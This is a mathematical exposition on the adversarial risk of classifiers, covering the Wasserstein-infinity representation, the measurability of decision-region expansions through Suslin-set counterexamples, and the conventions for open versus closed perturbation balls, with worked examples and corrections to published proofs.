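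With a measurable T*, the rest is short. The expectation of any nonnegative function under the distribution of a moved point is the expectation of that function evaluated at the moved point, so

R(f; P*) = E[ L(T*(X, Y), Y) ] = E[ sup { L(x′, Y) : x′ in B(X, ε) } ] = R(f; P, ε).

Since T* is an attack map, P* lies in the W∞ ball.

The W∞ distance between the original and the shifted distribution can be smaller than the distance the adversary moves the inputs. Suppose the predictor is constant, the inputs are equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. An attack map that swaps the two points moves every input by 0.1 but leaves the distribution unchanged, so the W∞ distance is 0.

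### Why no distribution in the ball has a higher risk

The proof that R(f; Q) ≤ R(f; P, ε) for Q in the W∞ ball uses a coupling that moves no mass farther than ε. We still need to prove that such a coupling exists. Fix a label y, and let P_y and Q_y be the distributions of inputs with that label under P and Q. By the definition of W∞, for every n there is a coupling πₙ of P_y and Q_y that moves no mass farther than ε + 1/n.

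In 2019 Pydi and Jog used a compactness argument to obtain from the couplings πₙ a coupling with moves of at most ε. Every πₙ has the same marginals, P_y and Q_y, so for any δ > 0 there is one bounded set outside which every πₙ has probability less than δ. This condition is called tightness, and by Prokhorov's theorem it implies that a subsequence converges in distribution to a limit π, which is also a coupling of P_y and Q_y. For any r > ε, the pairs of points more than r apart form an open set, which has probability zero under πₙ once 1/n is below r − ε. The probability of an open set under the limit π is at most the limit inferior of its probabilities along the subsequence, so this set also has probability zero under π. Since this holds for every r > ε, π moves a point farther than ε with probability zero.

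Khim and Loh's conclusion is correct because convergence in distribution is enough, but their proof uses a stronger form of convergence that boundedness does not guarantee. They take the displacements under a similar sequence of couplings and extract a subsequence that converges with probability one, on the grounds that all displacements lie in a bounded set. Independent coin tosses, written as 0 and 1, are also bounded, but along any fixed subsequence they keep switching forever with probability one.

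With such a coupling for each label, the inequality holds for every Q in the ball. Since P* is in the ball and attains equality, the supremum over the ball is a maximum and equals the adversarial risk.

Pydi and Jog's 2019 theorem covers discrete labels, and Liu and colleagues extend it to labels in an interval. The proof works for uncountably many labels because it doesn't need to join the couplings for different labels into one. The definition of the ball needs a small correction, however. Liu and colleagues require the W∞ condition to hold for every label, but it should be required only for almost every label, as Pydi and Jog word it, because when each single label has probability zero, the distribution of inputs given a label is unique only up to a set of labels with probability zero.

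*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) fully characterizes the worst distributions for finitely many labels and a class of bounded losses that includes the bounded continuous ones. A distribution Q attains the adversarial risk exactly when some coupling keeps every label, stays within the budget and sends almost every input to a worst point in its ball. An adversary therefore gains nothing against a fixed predictor by moving inputs at random. An optimal random strategy can only mix worst points that are tied. If almost every ball has just one worst point, P* is unique.

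### A worked example

Let X be uniform on the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, let every label be 0, and let ε = 0.1. The predictor is f(x) = |x − 0.5| and the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label, so the loss at x is the distance from x to 0.5. Every ε-ball around a point of that interval lies between 0.1 and 0.9, inside the unit interval, and the predictor and loss are both continuous.

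| Input x | Ball | Worst point | Loss at x | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The adversary moves every input 0.1 farther from 0.5, and the loss rises by 0.1 everywhere. The distance |X − 0.5| is uniform between 0 and 0.3, so the natural risk is 0.15 and the adversarial risk is 0.25.

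The attack map sends x to x − 0.1 when x is below 0.5 and to x + 0.1 when x is above 0.5. It moves the lower half of the data to the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 and the upper half to the interval from 0.6 to 0.9, so P* is uniform on these two intervals. Under P*, the distance from 0.5 is uniform between 0.1 and 0.4, and its mean is 0.25, which matches the adversarial risk. The W∞ distance from P to P* is exactly 0.1. It cannot be less, because P* has mass arbitrarily close to 0.1 and no original input lies below 0.2.

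At x = 0.5, the points 0.4 and 0.6 are tied, so "the worst point" does not define a value for the map. The rule of choosing the smallest first coordinate picks 0.4. Picking 0.6 would give the same P*, since X equals 0.5 with probability zero. Neither choice makes T* continuous, because its values are close to 0.4 just below x = 0.5 and close to 0.6 just above it. Continuity of the predictor and the loss therefore guarantees a measurable attack map, but not a continuous one.

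If every input were exactly 0.5, the tie would affect all of the data. P* could put all its mass on 0.4, all on 0.6, or split it between them in any proportion, and the risk would be 0.1 in every case.

Turning the predictor upside down changes the shape of P*. With f(x) = 0.5 − |x − 0.5|, the loss has a single peak at 0.5 and the adversary moves inputs towards it. All inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, a third of the data, can reach the peak, so P* puts probability 1/3 on the point 0.5 and spreads the rest uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7. P* therefore has no density, although the original distribution does. The natural risk is 0.35. The adversary raises the loss by the full 0.1 for inputs at least 0.1 from the peak and by 0.05 on average for the others, so the adversarial risk is about 0.433.

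### How much the risk can rise

Continuity guarantees that P* exists but puts no limit on the damage. For a limit, Liu and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a function can change. Let Lip(f) be the largest ratio of |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| to ‖x₁ − x₂‖, with the distance between inputs measured by the largest coordinate difference. Let Lip¹(ℓ) be the corresponding constant for the loss as a function of the prediction, taken over all labels. Their Lemma 2 states that if both are finite,

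R(f; P) ≤ R(f; P, ε) ≤ R(f; P) + Lip¹(ℓ)·Lip(f)·ε.

The attack map moves X to T*(X, Y), which changes the prediction by at most Lip(f)·ε and therefore the loss by at most Lip¹(ℓ)·Lip(f)·ε. Taking expectations gives the upper bound.

In the worked example both constants are 1, so the bound is 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, which equals the adversarial risk. For the upside-down predictor the constants are the same and the bound is 0.45, slightly above the true value of 0.433, because the adversary cannot use the whole budget on inputs near the peak. A linear predictor with weights w has Lip(f) = ‖w‖₁. Under the absolute loss its worst-case loss is |r| + ε‖w‖₁ for a residual r, so the bound is again exact. For f(x) = √|x − 0.5| the Lipschitz constant is infinite, so the lemma gives no bound, even though f is continuous and P* exists.

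For a network, the difficulty is finding Lip(f). Liu and colleagues bound it by a product of one factor per layer, and they cap this product in the networks whose error rates they study. The factor for the last layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. The factor for each earlier layer is the same row sum with the bias (the added constant) included, or 1 if that is larger. The predictor |x − 0.5| is itself a small ReLU network:

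|x − 0.5| = max(x − 0.5, 0) + max(0.5 − x, 0).

Its first layer has row sums of 1.5 and its last layer has a row sum of 2, so the product is 3, although the true constant is 1. The resulting bound on the adversarial risk is 0.45 instead of 0.25. Such bounds become useless in large networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and that loose upper bounds are on the order of a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

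Khim and Loh bound the adversarial risk by changing the predictor and leaving the data alone. For a loss that decreases with the margin, they replace the score at x with the score in the ball around x that is least favourable to the label. The natural risk of the changed predictor on the original data then equals the adversarial risk. For a network, computing the changed score is as hard as finding the worst perturbation, so they bound it by letting the adversary use a different perturbation on each path through the network. In the small network above, that adversary can push x up for the first unit and down for the second. For inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the output is then 0.2, whereas a single perturbation could achieve at most 0.1 + |x − 0.5|. For all other inputs, both adversaries achieve the same output. The average rises from 0.25 with a single perturbation to about 0.267, which is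 a much tighter bound than the product of row sums gives.

### The role of labels

Theorem 1 measures W∞ label by label, whereas Lemma 1 uses a joint distance between labelled inputs,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ + |y₁ − y₂|,

and P* is within ε of P in the W∞ distance built on it, because the attack changes no labels. But the joint ball also allows changes to real-valued labels, and these can cause a higher risk than any attack on the inputs.

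Suppose f is 0 everywhere, every label is 0, the loss is the absolute loss and ε = 0.1. No perturbation changes the prediction, so the adversarial risk is 0. The joint ball contains the distribution that leaves the inputs alone and changes every label to 0.1, and the natural risk of f on it is 0.1. If Theorem 1 used the joint ball instead of the label-by-label ball, its equality would be false, and it would give only an upper bound on the adversarial risk.

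The gap between the two depends on how steep the predictor is. Take f(x) = sx with s ≥ 0, a single input coordinate, the absolute loss, and labels far enough from the ends of their range. An adversary who can move only the input raises each loss by sε. An adversary who can divide a total perturbation of ε between input and label raises each loss by max(s, 1)ε, because moving the input adds s per unit and moving the label adds 1 per unit. For s = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the increases are 0.02 and 0.1. If s is at least 1, they are equal. The worked example has slopes of size 1, so both balls give 0.25 there.

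For class labels −1 and 1, the two balls coincide as long as ε is below 2. Changing a label adds 2 to the joint distance, so a coupling that stays within ε changes labels with probability zero and splits into one coupling of inputs for each label. Conversely, couplings for the two labels combine into a joint coupling. Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, ε is always small enough, since a ball of side 2ε fits into the unit cube only if ε is at most 1/2. In other units, ε can be too large. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the joint ball contains distributions in which every label is wrong.

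Tu and colleagues also use a joint distance, in which two different class labels are 1 apart. They need only an upper bound on the adversarial risk, so extra distributions in the ball can weaken their result but not make it false. Meunier and colleagues avoid the dependence on units. They assign a cost of 0 to any move that keeps the label and stays within ε, and an infinite cost to every other move. The adversary can therefore reach any distribution within a finite average cost of P without changing labels.

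## A decision region for which the definition breaks, and how it is repaired

The existence proof for continuous predictors and losses does not cover the 0-1 loss. For some Borel decision regions, the set of inputs on which an adversary can cause an error is not Borel, so its probability is undefined under a distribution defined only on Borel sets. The definition can be repaired either by extending the distribution to more sets or by assuming that the data have densities.

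### The risk as the probability of two expansions

Let A be the decision region, where the classifier gives label 1, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of inputs with labels 0 and 1. The adversary can cause an error on an input with label 0 exactly when the input lies in the expansion A⊕ε, the union of the balls B(a, ε) over all points a in A, and on an input with label 1 exactly when it lies in Aᶜ⊕ε. The adversarial risk weights the two probabilities by class:

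R(A; P, ε) = P(Y = 0)·P₀(A⊕ε) + P(Y = 1)·P₁(Aᶜ⊕ε).

If A consists of the nonnegative numbers and ε = 0.1, then A⊕ε contains every number from −0.1 upwards, and Aᶜ⊕ε contains every number below 0.1. The two sets overlap near the boundary of A, where the adversary can cause an error whatever the true label is. The number 0.1 itself is not in Aᶜ⊕ε, because the lowest point within reach is 0, which the classifier still labels 1.

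Changing A on a set of probability zero does not change the natural risk, but it can greatly change the adversarial risk. For example, suppose the data in the plane have a density and A is a vertical line. The natural risk is the same as if A were empty, yet A⊕ε is a strip of width 2ε, and the adversary can cause an error on every input with label 0 in that strip. Learning theory usually treats two classifiers as identical if they differ with probability zero. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, note that this convention may be unusable when an adversary can alter the data distribution. A very thin, very irregular region therefore can't be ignored just because it has probability zero.

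### Regions whose expansions are Borel

If A is open, so is A⊕ε, because it is a union of shifted copies of A. If A is closed, so is A⊕ε. To see this, let points xₙ of A⊕ε converge to x, and for each n choose a point aₙ of A within ε of xₙ. The points aₙ are bounded, so some subsequence converges to a point that belongs to A and lies within ε of x. The expansion of a union is the union of the expansions, so a countable union of closed sets also has a Borel expansion.

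On the real line, the expansion A⊕ε of any set A is Borel, even if A itself is not measurable. Let U be the union of the open intervals (a − ε, a + ε) over all a in A. U is open, and A⊕ε consists of U together with the endpoints a − ε and a + ε that are not in U. If x = a + ε is a right endpoint outside U, the interval (x − 2ε, x) lies in U and so contains no other such endpoint. These right endpoints are therefore at least 2ε apart, so there are only countably many. The same holds for the left endpoints. A⊕ε is thus the union of an open set and a countable set, and hence Borel.

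In higher dimensions there can be uncountably many added points, so this argument fails. Building up from open sets to all Borel sets step by step also fails, because that requires countable intersections as well as unions, and expansion does not preserve intersections. For example, the intervals (0, 1/n) have an empty intersection, whose expansion is empty, but the expansion of each interval contains 0.

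### A Borel region with a non-Borel expansion

Projection also does not always commute with decreasing intersections. The projection of a set S of pairs (t, s) is the set of all t such that (t, s) is in S for some s. In 1905 Henri Lebesgue wrongly assumed that projection commutes with these intersections and concluded that the projection of a Borel set in the plane is Borel. About ten years later Mikhail Suslin found the error and showed that some Borel sets have projections that are not Borel.

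Let S be such a set and C its non-Borel projection. We may assume that |s| ≤ ε for every pair (t, s) in S, because replacing s by (2ε/π)·arctan s puts it in that range without changing C. The counterexample places S in three-dimensional space so that the ball around a suitable test point can touch only points of S with one particular value of t. Expanding the region then has the same effect as projecting S.

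Luiro, Parviainen and Saksman (2012), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of p-Harmonious Functions*, give the first version of this example and credit it to Tapani Hyttinen. Their subject is a game in which two players push a token in small steps towards higher or lower payoffs, so they too need the supremum of a function over a ball. They bend S onto a cylinder. Pydi and Jog adapt the example to adversarial risk with a half-cylinder of radius ε, sending (t, s) to the point (t, s, √(ε² − s²)). The Euclidean distance from this point to the point (u, 0, 0) on the axis is

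√((u − t)² + ε²),

which is at most ε only if t = u. The expansion therefore contains (u, 0, 0) exactly when u is in C.

This works for Euclidean balls but not for cubes. The l-infinity distance between the same two points is the largest of |u − t|, |s| and √(ε² − s²). The last two never exceed ε, so the distance is at most ε exactly when |u − t| is. The part of the expansion that lies on the axis is therefore a copy of C⊕ε, which is Borel because it is an expansion on the line.

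For the l-infinity ball, a slanted plane does the job of the cylinder. Let

A = { (t, −t, s) : (t, s) in S }.

This region is Borel, since it consists of the points of the plane x₁ + x₂ = 0 for which (x₁, x₃) is in S. For each number u, take the test point

q(u) = (u + ε, −u + ε, 0).

The coordinates of q(u) differ from those of (t, −t, s) by ε + (u − t), ε − (u − t) and −s. The larger of the first two differences in absolute value is ε + |u − t|, and |s| is at most ε, so the l-infinity distance is ε + |u − t|. This is at most ε only if t = u. Hence q(u) is in A⊕ε exactly when (u, s) is in S for some s, that is, when u is in C. The cube around q(u) touches the slanted plane along a single edge, which consists of the points (u, −u, s) with |s| ≤ ε.

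The set of all u with q(u) in A⊕ε is C, which is not Borel. Since q is continuous, C would be Borel if A⊕ε were, so A⊕ε is not Borel.

The distances below are for ε = 0.1, u = 0.3 and a pair (t, s) with s = 0.06. The construction requires that only t = 0.3 gives a distance of at most 0.1.

| t | Half-cylinder, Euclidean distance | Half-cylinder, l-infinity distance | Slanted plane, l-infinity distance |
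|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 0.35 | 0.112 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 0.40 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

The same region, with the additional coordinates left free, is also a counterexample in more than three dimensions. Pydi and Jog state their lemma without naming a dimension, and Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, cite it for every dimension above one, but the construction uses three coordinates.

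The region causes a problem for the risk when the inputs with label 0 are at q(U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. (S may first have to be shifted so that the part of C between 0 and 1 is not Borel.) The first two coordinates of these inputs add up to 2ε instead of 0, so none of the inputs is in A and the classifier labels them all correctly. The adversary can cause an error exactly when U is in C, so the adversarial risk requires the probability of a set that is not Borel. The inputs with label 1 cause no difficulty. Every cube of positive size contains points off the slanted plane, so Aᶜ⊕ε is the whole space and the adversary can make the classifier err on all of these inputs.

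### First repair: complete the distribution

The completion of a distribution μ assigns probabilities to more sets without changing the existing ones. If E₁ ⊆ E ⊆ E₂ for two Borel sets E₁ and E₂ with μ(E₁) = μ(E₂), the completion gives E the same probability. A set is universally measurable if such a pair of Borel sets exists for every finite Borel measure, though the pair may depend on the measure.

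The expansion A⊕ε of a Borel set A is universally measurable. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) give a short proof in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*. The pairs (x, a) with a in A and ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε form a Borel set, and its projection onto x is A⊕ε. This makes A⊕ε an analytic set, meaning a projection of a Borel set, and every analytic set is universally measurable.

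The last fact is a classical theorem whose proof constructs the inner Borel set. Let C be a nonempty analytic set and μ a finite Borel measure. The outer measure μ*(C) is the smallest measure of a Borel set that contains C. Every nonempty analytic set is the image of the space of all infinite sequences of natural numbers under some continuous function. The image of the set of sequences whose first term is at most n increases to C as n grows, and its outer measure increases to μ*(C). Given δ > 0, we can therefore choose n₁ so large that the outer measure for n = n₁ is less than δ/2 below μ*(C). Among the sequences that remain, we then bound the second term by some n₂ large enough that the outer measure drops by less than a further δ/4, and continue in this way.

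Let K be the set of sequences that obey all the bounds. Each term has only finitely many possible values, so K is compact and g(K) is a compact subset of C. By compactness, g(K) is the intersection of the closures of the images at the successive stages. Each of those closures has measure greater than μ*(C) − δ, so μ(g(K)) is at least μ*(C) − δ. The union of the compact sets obtained for δ = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is a Borel subset of C with measure μ*(C). C is also contained in a Borel set of the same measure, so C is measurable for the completion of μ.

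Pydi and Jog conclude that the adversarial risk exists for every Borel decision region and every pair of class distributions if one completes the distributions. In the slanted-plane example, the part of C between 0 and 1 now has a length, which is the adversary's success rate on inputs with label 0.

A single shifted distribution also attains the risk. In the example, for every u in C, the adversary must move q(u) to a point (u, −u, s) with (u, s) in S, and choose s measurably. Pydi and Jog use a measurable selection theorem to prove that a suitable attack map exists for every Borel region. The map may be only universally measurable, but Frank and Niles-Weed show that any such map into Euclidean space agrees with a Borel map except on a set of probability zero. The adversarial risk of a Borel region is therefore its natural risk on shifted data, even if the expansion of the region is not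 Borel.

### Other losses

For a general loss L, the worst-case loss exceeds t exactly on the expansion of the set where L exceeds t. Pydi and Jog call a function upper semi-analytic if, for every t, the set where it exceeds t is analytic. Every Borel function is upper semi-analytic. The expansion of an analytic set is analytic by the same projection argument, so the worst-case loss is upper semi-analytic whenever the loss is. It is therefore universally measurable, and its expectation under the completed distribution exists, though it may be infinite. When the loss is Borel, the worst-case loss may not be Borel.

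Frank and Niles-Weed reach the same conclusion for Borel functions in their Theorem 1. They need it for surrogate losses, the smoother substitutes for the 0-1 loss that training algorithms minimise. They interpret every adversarial risk as an integral with respect to the completed distribution.

They state the theorem more generally, for universally measurable functions, and Awasthi and colleagues make the corresponding claim for sets. Both proofs rely on a false step. They apply the map (h, x) → (h, x + h) to B × A, where B is the cube of radius ε around the origin, and take the image to be B × (A⊕ε). If A contains only the origin, the image is just the diagonal, the set of pairs (h, h) with h in B, whereas B × (A⊕ε) is all of B × B.

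The Borel case does not depend on this step and is enough to define the risk of any Borel classifier. The stronger claim matters when a proof expands a region, takes the complement and expands again, as Awasthi and colleagues do in showing that a best classifier exists. The complement of an analytic set may not be analytic, so the projection argument may not apply a second time. Their paper had already needed a similar correction. The conference version made the claim for universally measurable sets in every metric space. The extended version restricts it to Borel sets in complete separable metric spaces, except in a separate argument for vector spaces, which contains the false step.

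### Second repair: data with densities

If both classes have densities, a set of volume zero has probability zero, and the adversarial risk exists for an even larger class of regions. A⊕ε lies between two simpler sets. It contains the open expansion, which is the set of points at a distance of less than ε from A, and is contained in the closed expansion, which is the set of points at a distance of at most ε. Here the distance from a point to A is the infimum of its distances to the points of A. The open expansion is an open set and the closed expansion is a closed set, whatever A is. For example, if A is the interval (0, 1] and ε = 0.1, the open expansion is (−0.1, 1.1), the closed expansion is [−0.1, 1.1], and A⊕ε is (−0.1, 1.1]. A⊕ε can differ from the open expansion only on the set E of points whose distance to A is exactly ε.

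Pydi and Jog show that E is porous. A set is porous if, for some fixed fraction α, every sufficiently small ball of radius r contains a ball of radius αr that misses the set. Take a point e of E and a radius r of at most ε. Since e is at distance ε from A, some point a of A satisfies

ε ≤ ‖e − a‖ < ε + r/4.

Move from e straight towards a by a distance of r/2, and call the new point z. The ball of radius r/4 around z lies inside the ball of radius r around e. For any point y in the small ball,

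‖y − a‖ ≤ r/4 + ‖e − a‖ − r/2 < ε.

Every such y is in the open expansion, so the small ball misses E. If a ball of radius r has its centre x outside E, the ball of radius r/4 around x either misses E or contains a point e of E. In the second case, the ball of radius 3r/4 around e fits inside the original one, and the argument above gives a ball of radius 3r/16 that misses E. Every ball of radius r therefore contains a ball of radius 3r/16 that misses E.

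A porous set E in d-dimensional space has volume zero. Each cube around a point of E, however small, contains a cube a quarter as wide that has no point of E in it, so E fills at most a fraction 1 − 4⁻ᵈ of the larger cube. But by Lebesgue's density theorem, the fraction of the cube that a measurable set fills tends to 1 around almost every point of the set as the cube shrinks. Both can hold only if E has volume zero.

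A⊕ε is therefore the union of an open set and a subset of a set of volume zero. Such a union is Lebesgue measurable, meaning that it lies between two Borel sets whose difference has volume zero. This holds even if A is not measurable, but requiring A to be Lebesgue measurable ensures that the natural risk exists too. When the distributions have densities, the open expansion, the closed expansion and A⊕ε all have the same probability, so all three give the same risk.

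### Why the densities matter

Data without a density can make the risk undefined for a Lebesgue measurable region, even after completion. Let V be a subset of the interval from 0 to 1 that has no length, and in the plane let

A = { (t, −t) : t in V }.

A is part of a line, so it has area zero and is Lebesgue measurable. The inputs with label 0 are at (U + ε, −U + ε), where U is again uniform between 0 and 1, so they lie on the line x + y = 2ε and have no density in the plane. The l-infinity distance from (u + ε, −u + ε) to (t, −t) is ε + |u − t|, as before, so the adversary can reach A exactly when u is in V. The adversarial risk would have to include the length of V, which does not exist. Completing the distribution doesn't help, because no two Borel sets of equal length exist with one contained in V and the other containing V.

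The natural risk on these inputs is zero, since A lies on the line x + y = 0, which contains no inputs. The expansion A⊕ε is also Lebesgue measurable. Its intersection with the line x + y = 2ε has no defined length, but the line has area zero, so A⊕ε still has a well-defined area. The intersection does matter under the data distribution, which gives the line probability 1.

Pydi and Jog's Theorem 2 overlooks this case. It states that the risk exists for every Lebesgue measurable region and every pair of class distributions, and it assumes densities only for the further conclusion that the closed expansion gives the same risk. The example shows that existence needs an assumption on the distributions as well. (For a Borel region the first repair works for all data, with or without densities.)

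The error is easy to make if one treats "universally measurable" and "Lebesgue measurable" as synonyms, as García Trillos and colleagues do in a remark on Euclidean space. Every universally measurable set is Lebesgue measurable, because dividing space into countably many unit cubes and weighting them turns volume into a finite measure with the same sets of measure zero. The converse fails for the region A in the plane, which is Lebesgue measurable but not measurable with respect to the uniform distribution on the segment that contains it.

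There are examples on the line too. Writing each number in V in binary and inserting a 0 after every digit gives a set of length zero. If a random number's binary digits are fair coin tosses in the odd positions and 0 in the even positions, the probability that it belongs to this set is undefined, because it would again have to equal the length of V, which is undefined.

The full chain of inclusions is

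Borel sets ⊂ analytic sets ⊂ universally measurable sets ⊂ Lebesgue measurable sets,

and every inclusion is strict. Suslin's projection C is analytic but not Borel. Its complement is universally measurable but not analytic, because Suslin also proved that if a set and its complement are both analytic, then both are Borel.

### Where the problem arises

Continuous networks with an ordinary threshold do not have this problem. If such a network predicts label 1 when a continuous score is positive, its decision region is open and the complement is closed, so both expansions are Borel. With several classes, a network usually predicts the label with the highest score and breaks ties by a fixed rule. For a given true label, the misclassified inputs are then defined by a finite combination of strict and non-strict inequalities between continuous scores. These inputs form a countable union of closed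 sets, so their expansion is also Borel. Decision trees are discontinuous, but they do not have the problem either, because they divide space into finitely many boxes.

When the data are discrete, the adversarial risk is well defined for every decision region. An image with eight-bit pixel values is one of finitely many points, and the completion of a distribution on finitely many points assigns a probability to every set. The adversarial risk on a test set is an average of finitely many worst-case losses.

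The difficulty appears in theorems about all classifiers. The smallest adversarial risk is an infimum over all Borel regions, and without a repair the risk of some of these regions is undefined. Restricting to simple regions does not always avoid the problem, because proofs often take limits. For example, Suslin's set S can be chosen to be a countable intersection of open sets, and the slanted region A is then the intersection of a decreasing sequence of open regions. Each of these open regions has an open expansion, but the expansion of A is not Borel.

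García Trillos and colleagues therefore say that the usual minimisation problem, with closed balls and Borel distributions, is "not well-formulated", and they restate it with the distributions extended to all universally measurable sets. Luiro and colleagues avoid the issue in their game by using open balls, because expanding any set by open balls gives an open set.

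## Boundary points and losses that jump: when no single shifted distribution attains the risk

So far the adversary has been able to move an input by any distance up to and including ε. Some papers allow only moves shorter than ε. Others count a region as reachable when its distance from the input is at most ε, even if no single point of the region is that close. These conventions can give different risks when inputs lie at distance exactly ε from a decision region. Separately, when the loss jumps, the natural risks on shifted data can come arbitrarily close to the adversarial risk without any shifted distribution attaining it.

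### Three conventions

Let A be the region where a classifier gives label 1, and let x be an input with label 0. With closed balls, the adversary can cause an error at x if some point of A lies at most ε away. With open balls, that point must lie less than ε away. With the closed expansion, the distance from x to A need only be at most ε.

The table shows which conventions count an error when the input is at −0.1 and ε = 0.1.

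| Region A | Open balls | Closed balls | Closed expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | no | no | yes |
| [0, 1] | no | yes | yes |
| [−0.01, 1] | yes | yes | yes |

The closed ball around −0.1 runs from −0.2 to 0. It misses (0, 1) but touches [0, 1] at 0, which the open ball excludes. The closed expansion of (0, 1) includes −0.1 because the region has points arbitrarily close to 0, but moving the input to any of them, such as 0.001, exceeds the budget. Pydi and Jog describe the closed expansion as a simple fix for the measurability problem, since a closed set is always Borel, but they point out that it can include inputs that cannot reach the region within the budget.

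Adding boundary points to a region does not change its distance from anything, so only closed balls distinguish (0, 1) from [0, 1].

Closed balls also work best when the budget is zero. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, note that other authors choose them because the adversarial problem reduces to the ordinary one at ε = 0. An open ball of radius zero is empty. The closed expansion of (0, 1) at ε = 0 is [0, 1], so an unperturbed input at 0 with label 0 would count as an error even though the classifier labels it correctly.

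### Why open balls raise no measurability problem

Morris and Murray use open balls to simplify the analysis. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) also use them in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. Expanding any set by open balls gives an open set, so for every t, the inputs whose worst-case loss exceeds t form an open set. The worst-case loss is therefore a Borel function, and its expectation exists without completing the distribution.

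A drawback of open balls is that even a continuous loss may have no worst point in them. For a linear classifier with nonzero weights and the logistic loss, the loss over the closed cube is largest at a corner, which the open cube does not contain. The supremum over the open cube is the same, because its points come arbitrarily close to that corner, but none of them attains it.

### When the conventions agree

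Bungert and colleagues write the open-ball risk as the natural risk plus the probability of a strip along the decision boundary. The strip contains the inputs with label 0 that lie outside A but less than ε from it, and the inputs with label 1 that lie inside A but less than ε from its complement. The three conventions differ only at the outer edge of this strip, where the distance is exactly ε. The edge has volume zero, so they give the same risk if both classes have densities.

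The conventions also agree at all but countably many budgets, whatever the data. The open-ball risk at ε is the limit of the closed-ball risks as the budget rises to ε, and the closed-expansion risk is their limit as the budget falls to ε. The conventions can therefore disagree only at budgets where the closed-ball risk jumps. That risk never decreases as the budget grows, so it has at most countably many jumps. In the example with the input at −0.1 and the region [0, 1], the conventions disagree only at a budget of 0.1.

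On a grid, the exceptional budgets are often the ones people use. For example, if pixel values must be whole numbers both before and after the perturbation and the budget is 8, an open ball allows each pixel to change by at most 7.

### The general representation theorem

If the loss L(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y) is a Borel function, then with closed balls

R(f; P, ε) = sup { R(f; Q) : Q in the W∞ ball of radius ε around P }.

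Neither the predictor nor the loss has to be continuous. Pydi and Jog prove this for finitely many labels in any complete separable metric space, and for upper semi-analytic losses, a wider class than Borel losses (Lemma 5.2 and Theorem 4). Frank and Niles-Weed prove it for Borel functions on Euclidean space (Lemma 3). They need this generality because they study the minimum of the risk over all Borel score functions, and a discontinuous score can make the loss jump even if the loss is a continuous function of the score.

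Two earlier versions cover fewer losses. Khim and Loh's version covers only losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Meunier and colleagues prove the equality for bounded, upper semicontinuous losses, which can have certain jumps, and show that some distribution attains the supremum.

The equality holds for closed balls but not for the other two conventions. Suppose, as before, that all the data are at −0.1 with label 0, and that ε = 0.1. For the region [0, 1], the open-ball risk is 0, but the W∞ ball contains the distribution with all its mass at 0, which has natural risk 1. For the region (0, 1), the closed-expansion risk is 1, but every distribution in the W∞ ball is supported on [−0.2, 0], where the classifier makes no errors. With finitely many labels, the open-ball risk equals the supremum over distributions at W∞ distance less than ε. This follows from applying the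 theorem to smaller budgets and letting them increase to ε.

Frank and Niles-Weed also prove a converse. If Q lies outside the W∞ ball, then some bounded continuous loss has a higher natural risk on Q than its adversarial risk on P. For example, let P have all its mass at 0 and Q all its mass at 0.15, with ε = 0.1. Take a loss that is 1 at 0.15 and falls linearly to 0 at 0.1 and 0.2. Its adversarial risk on P is 0 and its natural risk on Q is 1. In general, Strassen's theorem on couplings gives a closed set C whose probability under Q exceeds the probability of C⊕ε under P. The loss can then be a continuous function that equals 1 on C and drops quickly to 0 outside it.

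### Proof with nearly worst points

The coupling argument for continuous losses also works for Borel losses, so no distribution in the W∞ ball has a natural risk above the adversarial risk. The harder direction is to show that the ball contains distributions whose natural risks come arbitrarily close to the adversarial risk.

When the loss is continuous, the adversary can move each input to a point in its ball where the loss is largest. A Borel loss may not attain its supremum on some balls, but every ball contains points where the loss is close to the supremum. The adversary must choose one of these points measurably. Choosing the one with the smallest first coordinate no longer works, because the set of these points need not be closed and so may have no point with a smallest first coordinate.

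Fix a label y and a tolerance δ > 0, and let M(x) be the supremum of L(·, y) over B(x, ε). Suppose first that M is finite, and cut its range into steps of height δ. If M(x) > 0, there is exactly one whole number k ≥ 0 with

kδ < M(x) ≤ (k + 1)δ.

Since M(x) exceeds kδ, the ball around x contains a point a with L(a, y) > kδ, and the loss at any such point is less than δ below M(x). For each k, the pairs (x, a) with ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε and L(a, y) > kδ form a Borel set. The Jankov–von Neumann selection theorem states that one can choose a point a for every x that occurs in such a set of pairs, and that the choice can be universally measurable. The adversary uses the choice for k = 0 on inputs at the lowest step, the choice for k = 1 at the next, and so on, and leaves the inputs with M(x) = 0 where they are. (Pydi and Jog, and Frank and Niles-Weed, obtain this nearly optimal map from a ready-made theorem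 in a textbook by Bertsekas and Shreve.)

The map agrees with a Borel map except on a set of probability zero. If the Borel map sends an input out of its ball, we can reset it to leave that input in place. The result is an attack map T_δ. Let Q_δ be the distribution of (T_δ(X, Y), Y), which lies in the W∞ ball. Then

R(f; Q_δ) = E[ L(T_δ(X, Y), Y) ] ≥ R(f; P, ε) − δ.

Letting δ shrink to zero proves the equality. If the loss is unbounded on the ball around an input, the adversary moves that input to a point with a loss above 1/δ. When such inputs have positive probability, both sides of the equality are infinite.

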